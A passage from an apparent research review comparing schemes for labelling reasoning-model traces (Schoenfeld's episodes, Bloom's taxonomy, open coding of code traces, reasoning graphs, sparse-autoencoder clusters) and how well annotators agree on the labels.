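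Li and colleagues added an eighth label to the scheme, Answer, for a sentence that gives a final or provisional answer to the whole problem. They also dropped the paragraph labels, because a single level makes it simpler to compare models and count transitions.

The second change affects how to read the totals. R1's responses averaged 9,250 tokens, of which 36% were Implement, 31% Analyze, 10% Verify and 9% Explore, with the other four labels making up the remaining 14%. The Verify share can understate how much of a trace is checking. In the taxi trace, ten sentences, half of the total, belong to the check, but only two of them are labelled Verify. The rest are labelled Monitor, Plan or Implement. So the 10% does not conflict with the finding of Marjanović and colleagues that R1's long traces are long mainly because of reconstruction, since most of the work in a reconstruction cycle is more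 algebra.

To see how the labels vary over a trace, Li and colleagues cut each response into 25 equal parts. For each label, they worked out what fraction of its tokens fell in each part, and then averaged over responses. The reasoning models showed a common pattern:

- Read drops sharply after the opening.
- Analyze and Plan decline more gradually, and Explore is also concentrated early on.
- Implement rises to a peak in the middle and falls again.
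- Verify increases steadily towards the end.
- Monitor is high at both ends and low in between.
- Answer stays near zero until the end, where it shoots up.

The researchers call this a "cognitive heartbeat" with three phases: setting up, executing and converging on an answer.

Because the curves are scaled separately for each label, they show when a label tends to occur, not how much of the trace it fills. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens is split into 25 parts of 400. If 150 tokens are Monitor and 30 of those are in the last part, the Monitor curve there is 30/150 = 0.2, five times what it would be if the label were spread evenly. But Monitor fills only 7.5% of that part (30 of 400 tokens).

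Averaging can also create a shape that few individual traces have. If some traces had a burst of Monitor sentences at the start and others had one at the end, the average would be high at both ends even though no single trace was. R1's repeated cycles of solving and rechecking could similarly blur into one smooth hump of Implement, since they occur at different points in different traces. Li and colleagues tried to rule out an artefact of averaging by splitting the results by branch of mathematics. They found broadly similar shares in each, with some variation (Verify's share was 20% in geometry and 11% in applied mathematics). But these are total shares, which don't show the order of the sentences. Time curves for each branch would be a more direct test, and curves for individual traces would be better still.

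Answer spikes late even though the label covers provisional answers, and Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 reached one at the end of its first cycle, often long before it stopped. Perhaps first answers come late on olympiad problems. The guidebook may be another reason, because it assigns conclusions that follow a calculation to Implement, including "therefore, the sum of all possible values is 5", which could easily be the answer to a whole problem. The coded responses also include the final text for the user, which will nearly always end with an answer.

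The rise of Verify is more interesting because the sentence-level guidebook doesn't require checks to come late. It is also the part of the pattern that researchers have reproduced with other schemes.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy, named after the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, to classify what a lesson or an exam question demands of students. The revised version has six levels, from simple to complex: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. The taxonomy is unrelated to the bloom cycle of the four-stage scheme, and one bloom cycle could contain segments at all six levels.

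Li and colleagues rejected Bloom's taxonomy for their SAT study because its levels were meant for educational objectives and miss the back-and-forth of solving a problem. They also rejected George Pólya's four phases (understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back). Pólya wrote these as advice to students, and each phase covers many different activities. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, chose Bloom's levels because they wanted to label the type of thinking in a step rather than its place in a procedure. In their scheme, copying the question is Remember and rephrasing it is Understand, while both are Read in Schoenfeld's. Recalling a theorem is Remember in their scheme but Analyze in Schoenfeld's.

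Even labels with the same name do not cover the same sentences. One of their model examples includes "First, I need to figure out how many pages Julie has read so far". They label it Analyze because it breaks the task into parts, but under the SAT guidebook it would be Plan.

The study covered R1, three of its distilled models and three other open reasoning models. Each attempted 3,138 mathematics problems: 1,319 at grade-school level, another 1,319 with larger numbers substituted, and the 500 in MATH-500. Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, split the traces wherever the type of thinking changed and labelled the pieces.

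Apply was the most common level for every model but one, accounting for 27% to 44% of steps. Create stayed below 1%. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmarks, because textbook-style problems rarely require a new method. R1's steps were 33% Apply, 24% Understand, 19% Evaluate, 13% Analyze and 12% Remember. R1 kept reinterpreting the problem throughout its traces, whereas Understand steps mostly faded after the first fifth of the other models' traces.

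R1's 19% for Evaluate is not directly comparable with ThinkARM's 10% for Verify because the problems and units differ. The rules for labeling checks also differ. When a step involved more than one level, Llama had to choose the highest, so a recalculation done as a check counts as Evaluate, whereas in ThinkARM it would often be Implement.

The researchers found that traces progressed from Remember through Understand and Apply to Evaluate, an emergent ordering that they say mirrors Bloom's hierarchy. The match is looser than they suggest, because Analyze comes after Apply in Bloom's hierarchy but peaked in the first fifth of the traces' length, before Apply reached its plateau. The hierarchy also ranks kinds of thinking by complexity, not by the order in which people do them. Put more simply, the models state the problem, work on it and check the result. This is close to what ThinkARM found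 with different labels and a different annotator, although the two studies had four reasoning models in common.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also used 250 problems on whether an informal argument is valid and 250 on the correct order of adjectives. The balance of categories differed considerably from that in mathematics. Traces about arguments had more Analyze and Understand, while those about adjectives had little Apply throughout. Evaluate still rose towards the end in both, but it was also common in the middle, where the task itself was to judge validity or word order.

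Their comparison of traces with final answers supports the view that summaries and answers are a poor basis for a taxonomy. Across all seven models, 19% of the steps in the traces were classed as Evaluate, compared with 5% of those in the answers. Remember and Apply together accounted for 73% of the steps in the answers.

### Seventeen categories from logic and psychology

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, drew on several traditions at once, including formal logic, theories of education and research on how people monitor their own thinking. Their scheme has five groups and 17 categories:

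| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Problem definition, problem structuring, information organisation |
| Inference | Deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inferring the likeliest explanation) |
| Judgment | Principle selection, evaluation of alternatives, conclusion decision |
| Suggestion | Strategic planning, branch changing, hypothesis generation, analogy recall |
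| Reflection | Self-monitoring, counterfactual thinking, causal attribution, strategy regulation |

The last group has the finest distinctions. "Let me check that" is self-monitoring, working out why an attempt failed is causal attribution, and changing the approach as a result is strategy regulation. Much of this would fall under Verify or Evaluate in the other schemes.

The core dataset has 277,534 steps from mathematics traces, mostly R1's. People labelled 9,841 of the steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest after an automated procedure had repeatedly revised Gemini's instructions to bring its labels closer to the experts'. A step is a paragraph and can have more than one label, though 82% have exactly one.

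Chen and colleagues report that traces ending in a correct answer contained more information organisation, such as restating an intermediate result before using it. Hypotheses and analogies came later in traces ending in a wrong answer, where the average hypothesis appeared 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in correct traces. Checks after a first answer were mostly shallow. R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections were to the formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In ten problems that the researchers examined closely, many steps seemed dispensable, because R1 could often still reach the right answer after they replaced a step with an incompatible one and let it continue.

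The most useful finding is that R1 often writes that it is checking but seldom works out what went wrong. A count of Verify sentences would not separate the two. To see whether this matters, the researchers took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace off after the answer, and prompted the model to consider causes, alternatives and a change of strategy. The models then got 43 of them right, but the study does not report how many they would have got right with a plain instruction to try again. Because all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, a second attempt could only help, and the test cannot show how often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

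There is some evidence that the fine categories are worth the extra effort. When Chen and colleagues merged them into the five groups, Suggestion was almost equally common in correct and incorrect traces (about 15% in each), which hid the difference in when hypotheses and analogies occurred.

### How the schemes fit together

Going by their definitions, the schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Stage | Episodes (sentences) | Bloom's levels | Chen and colleagues |
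|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Read | Remember, Understand | Problem definition |
| Bloom cycle | Analyze, Plan, Implement, some Explore, first Answer | Mainly Apply, with Understand and Analyze | Problem structuring, Inference, Suggestion |
| Reconstruction cycle | Monitor, Verify, Explore, then more Analyze, Plan and Implement | Evaluate, Apply | Reflection, branch changing, Inference |
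| Final decision | Answer, sometimes Verify | Evaluate, Remember | Conclusion decision |

Most labels appear in more than one row. The four stages depend on position, so the same calculation can belong to the bloom cycle or to a reconstruction cycle. The other schemes label what a passage does, wherever it occurs, so the total share of each episode isn't enough to recover the stages. The order of the labels might be enough, because ThinkARM's first Answer sentence should mark the end of the bloom cycle. That would work only if annotators reliably labelled interim answers as Answer, and the rule about conclusions makes this doubtful.

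### For and against starting from a theory

One advantage of a borrowed scheme is that other researchers can reuse it instead of inventing their own, and readers who know the scheme can interpret their results. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning, tested whether its method cut some kinds of step more than others. The researchers trained a classifier on ThinkARM's labels, applied the same eight categories, and found that the balance of episodes had barely changed.

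A theory also supplies categories for steps that never appear in the traces, which lets researchers report that those steps are missing. A researcher who derives labels only from the traces will not think of labels for them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) coded the traces of AI systems doing research with ideas from the philosophy of science, including Karl Popper's falsification, in which a scientist tries to prove a hypothesis wrong.

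Li and colleagues stress a further advantage, that researchers have tested Schoenfeld's definitions on people for decades. This advantage is weaker than it might be, because the definitions have changed somewhat. Schoenfeld's episodes were stretches of a recorded session, but researchers coding R1's traces label individual sentences, and they have added two labels and moved some boundaries. The earlier research on students cannot show where those boundaries should go. For example, the SAT guidebook puts introducing a symbol under Analyze. The ThinkARM guidebook puts "Let me set a = 1" under Implement, but it lists "Let's denote ..." under Analyze in one place and under Implement in another.

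The main objection to theory-led coding is that any trace can be made to fit the theory. Neither episode guidebook has a "none of these" label, and the Monitor label covers remarks that "don't fit neatly into the other problem-solving stages". Every sentence therefore gets an episode label, so dividing R1's traces into episodes provides no evidence for the theory. R1's mathematics traces can equally be divided into Bloom's levels or the 17 categories of Chen and colleagues.

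Some of the supporting evidence is similarly circular. Li and colleagues argue that the labels capture real differences in behaviour because each episode has its own vocabulary, with "maybe" typical of Explore. But the guidebook given to GPT-5 for labelling lists "maybe" as an indicator of Explore, so the word counts show that GPT-5 followed its instructions.

Labels can also make odd behaviour look like thought. In the study by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had more than twice as much Remember as most of the other models, with a surge at the end of its traces. When they read some of these traces, they found that the model often finished by repeating its answer and the required format over and over, which "Remember" describes poorly. Chen and colleagues give an example of analogy recall in which R1 settles on a formula for counting Sudoku grids "according to references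 I found". R1 presumably had no references to consult, so the passage may be closer to invention than to recall.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to such language, arguing that calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking" implies that it resembles the steps a person would take, and that this has led to questionable research. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) adds that any meaning people find in a trace might be a coincidence, arising from similar explanations in the training data rather than from the model carrying out the matching computation. It allows that the traces improve the model's answers. Chen and colleagues accept part of the criticism in advance by calling their categories "descriptive templates" and making no claim about mechanisms, which is more cautious than referring to a "cognitive heartbeat".

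A poor scheme can fail visibly, so the objection that anything can be made to fit goes too far in one respect. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators tried to classify traces from two versions of the Qwen3 model as formal reasoning, everyday reasoning, mixed or undetermined. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the ordinary one. A revised scheme raised the first to 0.48 but the second only to 0.19. Distinctions that sound sensible may be impossible to draw in the text. The episodes have at least passed that test, with kappas of roughly 0.8 between the best machine annotators and people.

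A harder test would use the falsifiable part of Schoenfeld's theory, which holds that people fail on unfamiliar problems largely because they commit to an approach and do not reconsider it. R1's round-table trace doesn't fit this well, because R1 reconsiders many times yet keeps its mistaken assumption about Pierre's seat. Those reconsiderations would get many Monitor and Verify labels, so by label counts R1 resembles the mathematician more than the students. But the Monitor label doesn't distinguish a comment such as "I don't know exactly where to start", which preceded two minutes of analysis in Schoenfeld's recordings, from a "Wait" in R1's traces, which may precede the same calculation again.

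## Letting categories emerge from the traces

A scheme borrowed from a theory has no label for behaviour that the theory doesn't mention. Some researchers have therefore tried to derive their categories from the traces, by reading them, by asking a language model to describe them, or by grouping sentences according to the reasoning model's internal activity.

### Open coding of programming traces

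In open coding, annotators write a short description of what each passage does, then merge similar descriptions until they have a manageable set of categories. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for programming in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*. They gave 230 Python tasks to five open models, including a small distilled version of R1, and collected 1,150 traces. Each task was the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do.

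Two experienced programmers openly coded 725 of the traces. They then applied the resulting actions to the other 425, set aside any trace that didn't fit, and as a result added one more action, the style check. This brought the total to 15:

| Phase | Actions |
|---|---|
| Requirements gathering | Identify the task, understand its context, identify constraints |
| Solution planning | Recall knowledge, work out the program's logic, compare solutions, recognise ambiguity |
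| Implementation | Draft partial code, write complete code |
| Reflection | Create unit tests, explore alternatives, identify edge cases, identify flaws, check style, assert that the code is right |

Several of these have no close counterpart in the schemes for mathematics. A unit test states what a function should return for a particular input. For a function that recognises valid internet addresses, for example, R1's distilled model writes that "192.168.0.1" should return True. The model cannot run the code inside its trace, so it has to work out the result by reasoning. Recognising ambiguity also matters more in programming, because many tasks depend on project code the model cannot see, whereas a competition mathematics problem normally includes everything needed to solve it.

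Halim and colleagues recorded which actions occurred in each trace, not how much of the trace each one filled. The most common combination contained 12 of the 15 actions and appeared in 207 traces. They conclude that the models generally follow a human-like coding workflow. But their four phases closely resemble the usual stages of a software project, which two programmers would have known well. Annotators can add unexpected categories during open coding, but they still read the traces with their own expectations.

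Some of the study's category names credit the model with too much, as Chen and colleagues' "analogy recall" does. In the study's example of knowledge recall, the model distilled from R1 writes that a Python dictionary's "popitem" method removes the least frequently used item, but it actually removes the most recently added one.

### A codebook in three phases

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, developed their categories from one set of traces, then tested and applied them on different traces. They studied four open models on two kinds of task, writing Python functions and fixing real bugs in open-source projects.

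In phase A, annotators developed a codebook from 48 traces in four rounds. Each round included short, medium and long traces, half of which had led to correct code, though the annotators didn't know which. They stopped when they saw no more repeated patterns that needed a new category. In phase B, three annotators independently labelled eight new traces and clarified the rules for borderline cases. In phase C, two of them applied the codebook to another 104 traces, containing 3,943 segments, and a third annotator helped settle disagreements.

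The codebook has six categories:

- Sensemaking: restating or clarifying the task.
- Diagnosis and localisation: explaining a failure or finding the faulty code.
- Strategy formation: choosing how to write or repair the code.
- Verification: checking a proposed answer.
- Revision and repair: changing an earlier idea or draft after finding a problem.
- Closure: stating that the answer is ready.

Diagnosis and localisation made up 46.1% of the segments in bug-fixing traces and none of those in code-writing traces, where there was no faulty program to diagnose. Verification made up 34.3% of segments in code writing but only 4.8% in bug fixing. The first two rounds of phase A covered only code writing, so if the annotators had stopped there, their codebook would probably have lacked diagnosis and localisation, the largest category in bug fixing.

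To limit the work, Huang and colleagues excluded traces of more than 3,000 tokens from phase C. In their main runs, the median trace from one of the models, Qwen3-32B, exceeded that limit on bug fixing and on one of the two sets of code-writing problems. The annotators therefore saw relatively few of the very long traces, in which reconsideration is likely to be most common. The codebook also has no category for drafting code, although drafting takes up 1,541 tokens of one trace that the study describes in detail.

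### Finding sequences with fixed labels

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, looked for recurring sequences of steps in 3,376 traces from R1-0528 (an updated version of R1) and a smaller model distilled from it. They took their labels, a set of eight actions, from earlier studies rather than from the traces, refined them, and had two language models apply them.

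The sequences did come from the data. Yin and colleagues first merged neighbouring segments with the same label, so that "design, design, recall, design, verify, verify" became "design, recall, design, verify". They then searched for sequences that were more common in one programming task than in the others, allowing other actions in between. The sequence "understand the problem, design a solution, plan the implementation, verify" occurred in 91.4% of R1-0528's traces for writing code and 17.0% of its traces for other tasks. To qualify, a sequence only had to occur in more than 5% of a task's traces and be at least 3 percentage points more common there than elsewhere.

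The characteristic sequence for predicting a program's output was understanding the problem, followed by verification and reflection on the reasoning. The researchers call this "state tracing" because the models work through the program and track its variables. None of the eight actions describes such tracing, so much of it seems to have been labelled as verification, even though it is the main work here and not a check on earlier work.

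The available labels may also explain why Yin and colleagues describe verification as central to debugging, while Huang and colleagues find it rare in bug fixing. The two studies used different models and bugs, but they also used different labels, and only Huang and colleagues had a category for finding a fault. Researchers using a fixed list of labels can discover new sequences of those labels, but the list can't show them that a label is missing.

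### Labels proposed by a language model

In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) wanted to label reasoning steps while a model was still writing, so that software could stop it once it had probably found the answer. They sampled 100 traces on competition mathematics from two models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, and split them at paragraph breaks into 6,897 steps. To develop their categories, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify the different types of step and suggest labels, without giving it a list to choose from.

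GPT-4o-mini produced 162 different labels for the distilled model's steps and 179 for QwQ's. The researchers inspected these by hand and merged those with similar meanings into a taxonomy of 13 types, called ReasonType. Three of the types show how the merging worked:

| ReasonType label | Some of the labels for R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Some of the labels for QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition recall | Recall of relevant concepts | Rule recall, definition explanation |
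| Verification | Confirmation, verification | Backward calculation, assumption checking |
| Self-talk | Plan of action, comparison of options | Confirmation, reflection |

The other types include problem restatement, formula substitution, exploration and final answer.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the initial labels, but people decided which differences to keep. They put "confirmation" under verification for one model and under self-talk for the other. That may be right if the steps differed, but it shows that the mapping was not automatic. Self-talk also combines planning with reflection, which the schemes based on Schoenfeld's episodes separate into Plan and Monitor.

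To test whether the labels were meaningful, Belkhiter and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise three of the types. The classifiers did well with the real labels but found almost none of the right steps when the researchers shuffled the labels. This rules out labels unrelated to the text, but it doesn't show that these 13 types are the right ones, since a classifier could also learn to recognise sentences that contain a number.

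### From a list of labels to a graph

All these schemes describe a trace as a list or sequence. They can record that R1 is verifying something but not which earlier statement it is verifying. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) address this in *REASONINGFLOW* by adding labelled links between steps. They designed the labels themselves and annotated 30 traces by hand, all from an early version of QwQ working on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems.

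Each step becomes a node in a graph. The eight node labels are planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion, and a ninth marks the text of the question. A link runs from an earlier step to a later one and has one of 14 labels, in three groups:

- Planning links show, for example, that a result prompted a plan, or that one plan is an alternative to another.
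- Reasoning links connect premises to conclusions, plans to the steps that carry them out, and statements to later restatements or corrections.
- Evaluation links show that a later step supports an earlier one, refutes it or expresses uncertainty about it.

No node has the label "verification". Verification is instead a pattern of nodes and links. In one trace, QwQ has to find the frequency that an observer hears when a source of sound approaches at 0.6 times the speed of light:

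1. QwQ calculates a frequency of 1,000 Hz (a reasoning node).
2. It writes, "Let me double-check the formula" (a planning node). A link labelled "frontier-verify" runs from the calculation to this plan.
3. It recalls a formula that doesn't fit the problem, then a second one, and observes that the second is the formula it used earlier.
4. It concludes that the result should be correct. A "support" link connects the original calculation to this conclusion.

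A program can search for the pattern of a statement, a plan to check it, and a later step that follows from the plan and supports or refutes the statement. In the invented taxi trace from the previous section, the links would show that the sentences from "Let me double-check the 6" onwards all check that one number, which the paragraph labels don't show.

The graph does not record how good a check is. QwQ checks its formula by recalling the same formula, which is weak support. The formula is also for light, while the question is about sound, and QwQ never resolves the mismatch. A thorough check would have produced the same pattern of links.

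In the 30 traces, QwQ seems to have evaluated its work more often than it corrected it. Of all the links, 41.0% led from premises to conclusions, 8.3% were one of the three kinds of evaluation, and only 0.2% were corrections. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that R1 and QwQ rarely fixed a wrong answer by reflecting on it, though a model can also recover from an error by starting a new line of reasoning without directly correcting the old one.

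The main drawback is how much work the annotation takes. Traces in this sample averaged about 44 nodes, and 44 nodes have 946 possible pairs, any of which might need a link. The traces averaged about 1,550 tokens, and R1's much longer responses to olympiad problems would be far harder to annotate this way.

### Sorting sentences by the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If sentences with similar roles have similar activations, a computer could group the sentences without anyone first defining the roles.

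Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea on nine reasoning models, four of them distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a simple network that learns to describe each list of numbers with a few features and then rebuild the list from them. The procedure has five steps:

1. The reasoning model answers 12,102 exam questions from many subjects, and a program splits the traces into about 430,000 sentences.
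2. For one layer of the model, the program averages the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. This gives a single list of numbers, x, for each sentence. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, x might contain 1,536 numbers.
3. An encoder gives the sentence a score on each of n features, keeps the three strongest scores and sets the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc)).
4. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from those three scores: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.
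5. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², as small as possible.

Suppose the autoencoder has five features and a sentence scores 0.2, 3.1, 0.1, 1.4 and 0.6 on them. The encoder keeps the three highest scores, 3.1, 1.4 and 0.6. Each feature has its own direction w, a list of numbers, and the decoder uses these to rebuild the sentence as 3.1w₂ + 1.4w₄ + 0.6w₅ + b_dec. Feature 2 has the highest score, so the sentence belongs mainly to category 2.

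Sparse autoencoders used to study language models usually have a very large number of features. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50, to force the features to capture the broadest differences between sentences.

### Choosing and naming the clusters

Because the autoencoder does not determine how many categories there should be, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten sizes in each of six layers, or 60 combinations per model. A language model then scored each set of categories on how accurately it could sort sentences using the category descriptions, how well sentences fitted their assigned categories, and how many pairs of categories had clearly different descriptions.

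The average score tended to rise with the number of categories, but most of the improvement came by 10 to 20 categories. The researchers used this leveling-off to guide their choice of 5 to 15 categories, depending on the model. This is a reasonable compromise between detail and simplicity, but it doesn't show that a model has, say, 15 kinds of reasoning step.

Another language model, o4-mini, named the clusters. It was given the 100 sentences that activated a feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster, and was told to identify their "precise cognitive function". The prompt also had optional space for five example categories. Venhoff and colleagues argue that naming does not reintroduce assumptions about which categories should exist, because the autoencoder has already formed the clusters. This is true of how the sentences are grouped, but the names can still introduce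 such assumptions.

A person named 15 clusters from one model without seeing o4-mini's names for them. Eight of the names matched, six partly matched and one did not. The person tended to describe the subject matter, writing "Calculate physical properties" for a cluster that o4-mini named "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers think that o4-mini better captured the role of the sentences. But o4-mini had been instructed to look for a cognitive function, so it would probably have named one even for a cluster that the autoencoder had formed by topic.

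The evidence that the clusters are distinct is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers planned to measure how different the features' directions were, but nearly all the directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1 (the maximum). They instead compared the written descriptions of the categories, which can differ a great deal even when the underlying directions are similar.

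This may also affect their stability test. They trained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points and found that 93.3% of the features in one run had a match in another, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.7. If the directions within each run are almost parallel, unrelated features might also pass that threshold. The similarity of mismatched pairs would show whether this is a problem, but they don't report it.

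### Searching a larger set of features

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the smallest model distilled from R1. They took the activations at the break that ends each step instead of averaging over a sentence. They then asked GPT-5 to label steps as reflection, backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and looked for the features most active in each group. They did not try to name each feature because there were so many.

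On the researchers' map, the features for reflection and backtracking lay close together. They were fairly distinct from the features for other steps but much less so from each other. This suggests that the difference between rechecking an answer and trying a new method, which is important in the four-stage scheme, may be less sharp inside this model. But the features could also be responding to particular words. A simple rule based on phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" gave the same label as GPT-5 for more than 85% of steps.

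Zhang and colleagues call their method unsupervised, which is accurate for the autoencoder's training, but people chose what to look for in its features. GPT-5 had definitions of reflection and backtracking from the start. The researchers also decided in advance to look for confidence, the study's main new behaviour, by searching for directions that made the model's next-word predictions more certain. Adding such a direction also made reflection and backtracking less frequent.

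They also found separate groups of features for short and long responses. Length is a property of the whole response, not a kind of reasoning step, so a cluster of activations does not always correspond to a kind of step.

### Which categories recur

Going by their definitions, the four lists that people compiled or edited line up roughly like this:

| What a passage does | Halim and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Belkhiter and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
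|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates or clarifies the task | Task identification, context understanding | Sensemaking | Problem restatement | Restatement |
| Recalls knowledge | Knowledge recall | None | Definition recall | Fact |
| Plans | Control flow construction | Strategy formation | Part of self-talk | Planning |
| Carries out the work | Partial and complete code | None | Formula substitution | Reasoning |
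| Checks a result | Unit tests, edge cases, flaw identification | Verification | Verification | A pattern of links |
| Changes course | Alternative exploration | Revision and repair | Exploration | "Alternative plan" link |
| Finishes | Self-assertion | Closure | Final answer | Conclusion |

Restating the task, planning, checking, changing course and finishing appear in all four schemes, and in some form in those that started from Schoenfeld's theory. Recalling knowledge and carrying out the work are nearly as common. The cluster that o4-mini named "Applying Known Formulas" is close to formula substitution.

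Other categories appear in only one of the lists. Halim and colleagues include a style check, Huang and colleagues include diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues give assumptions and examples their own labels, which they need for mathematical proofs. Most of these differences follow from the tasks, so a category that appears in only one list is not necessarily a mistake.

### Is the recurrence independent confirmation?

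Belkhiter and colleagues point out that their categories overlap with earlier taxonomies, including the four-stage scheme, and they cite Venhoff and colleagues to support having about 13 categories. This overlap is weaker evidence for the categories than it would be if the teams had worked independently, because they knew some of the earlier work. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, cite Marjanović and colleagues when they define a reasoning mechanism.

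The annotating models are a less obvious source of overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, before R1 existed, so it could not have learned the R1 taxonomies. The company's o4-mini probably had not learned them either, since it came out in April 2025, the same month Marjanović and colleagues published theirs. But both models' training data probably included a great deal about Pólya, Schoenfeld and Bloom, and about problem solving in general, so the models may well have used the vocabulary of those theories to name steps. Later models could have learned the R1 taxonomies as well, which will make agreement between their labels and an older taxonomy harder to interpret.

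The studies also share much of their material, since each used R1 or a model distilled from it, a version of QwQ, or both. DeepSeek selected for some of the recurring steps, so researchers who study R1's distilled models should expect to find those steps whatever method they use.

Two programmers reading code and a language model describing algebra both produced categories for recalling knowledge and for checking. The person who named the 15 clusters without seeing o4-mini's names often chose similar ones. This makes it unlikely that one team invented the broad categories. But these categories would fit most written solutions to a problem, including a student's homework, so we learn little from their recurrence about what is distinctive in R1.

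Comparing which sentences each method groups together would be more informative, because two teams can use the word "verification" for different sentences. Researchers could give the same traces to people who had never seen a taxonomy of reasoning, to a language model and to a sparse autoencoder, and measure how often any two sentences ended up in the same group. Agreement on the groups would be much harder to attribute to a shared vocabulary.

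## How well annotators agree on the labels

Researchers have rarely compared which sentences different methods group together. They have more often tested something simpler, whether two annotators who use the same scheme give the same label to the same text. Several of the studies described so far report a figure for this agreement, and two others add useful comparisons. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o mark nine behaviours, such as planning and self-correction, as present or absent in 15,282 responses from 15 models. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, marked the points where a model changes its approach and the points where it proposes an answer.

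| Scheme | Segment | Annotators compared | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, SAT study (Li and colleagues) | Sentence | GPT-4.1 and people | 30% of 3,087 | 80.5% | 0.764 |
| Episodes, ThinkARM (Li and colleagues) | Sentence | GPT-5 and people | 7,067 | 86.33% | 0.83 |
| 17 categories (Chen and colleagues) | Paragraph | Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | Drawn from 9,841 | – | 0.811 (micro), 0.594 (macro) |
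| Programming actions (Halim and colleagues) | Whole trace | Two people | 425 | – | 0.7054 |
| Behaviours (Nyandwi and colleagues) | Whole trace | GPT-4o and three other models | 600 | 83.7% to 88.8% | 0.46 to 0.56 (means) |
| Six of those behaviours | Whole trace | GPT-4o and people | 120 | 95.1% | 0.902 |
| Changes of approach, proposed answers (Liang and colleagues) | Marked point | Two people | 50 traces | – | 0.74, 0.69 |
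| Formal or everyday reasoning (*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*) | Whole trace | Two people | 34 per model | – | 0.29 (reasoning model), 0.15 (ordinary model) |

The four-stage scheme is missing because Marjanović and colleagues inspected GPT-4o's labels without reporting a rate of agreement.

### What the figures compare

These kappas can't be used to rank the schemes, because the schemes differ in how many labels they have and how common each label is. The SAT study has seven labels and chance agreement of about 17%, so GPT-4.1's accuracy of 80.5% gives a kappa of 0.764. Nyandwi and colleagues' judges made yes-or-no decisions, some about behaviours that nearly every response contains. On two of the text-only benchmarks, for example, GPT-4o found planning in about 90% of responses. Chance agreement at that rate is 82%, which is why raw agreement of 84% to 89% can correspond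 to a kappa of only about 0.5.

Neither study of episodes reports how well people agree with one another. Li and colleagues trained the SAT annotators until their agreement "reaches a certain level", but they don't give the level. Without it, GPT-5's score of 0.83 in the ThinkARM study is hard to interpret. GPT-5 is about as good as another person if trained people agree with one another at 0.85, but clearly worse if they agree at 0.95.

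Some of the high figures may also be partly due to annotators seeing a model's labels first. Chen and colleagues had Gemini label the steps, then asked experts to correct the labels. An expert who was unsure about a step may have left Gemini's label in place, which would count as agreement. Nyandwi and colleagues' manual check produced a kappa of 0.902, far above the 0.46 to 0.56 between GPT-4o and other models. The check covered only six behaviours, which may have been the easier ones. If the checkers saw GPT-4o's labels before deciding, that would also have raised the figure.

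This objection applies less to Halim and colleagues' agreement score of 0.7054, because two programmers labelled the 425 traces independently. But the same two people had developed the scheme, so newcomers would probably agree less often.

Two of the figures for episodes need a further caution. GPT-4.1's 80.5% applies to the 30% of SAT sentences that Li and colleagues set aside for testing. With the same kind of prompt, including both guidebook and examples, its accuracy on all 3,087 sentences was only 68.1%, which implies about 63% on the rest. Such a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance if the test sentences were a random sample, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. The discrepancy in ThinkARM matters less. The paper reports 7,067 hand-labelled sentences, but its error tables add up to 7,799. The 86.33% applies to the larger number, while 7,067 is consistent with the count of sentences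 from reasoning models alone, on which GPT-5 scored 86.02%.

### What a guidebook adds

Li and colleagues tested how much their written rules helped by giving three language models the labelling task with and without them. GPT-4.1 improved as follows:

| Prompt | Paragraph accuracy | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.444 | 0.595 |
| With labelled examples | 0.559 | 0.604 |
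| With the guidebook | 0.740 | 0.676 |
| With both | 0.757 | 0.681 |

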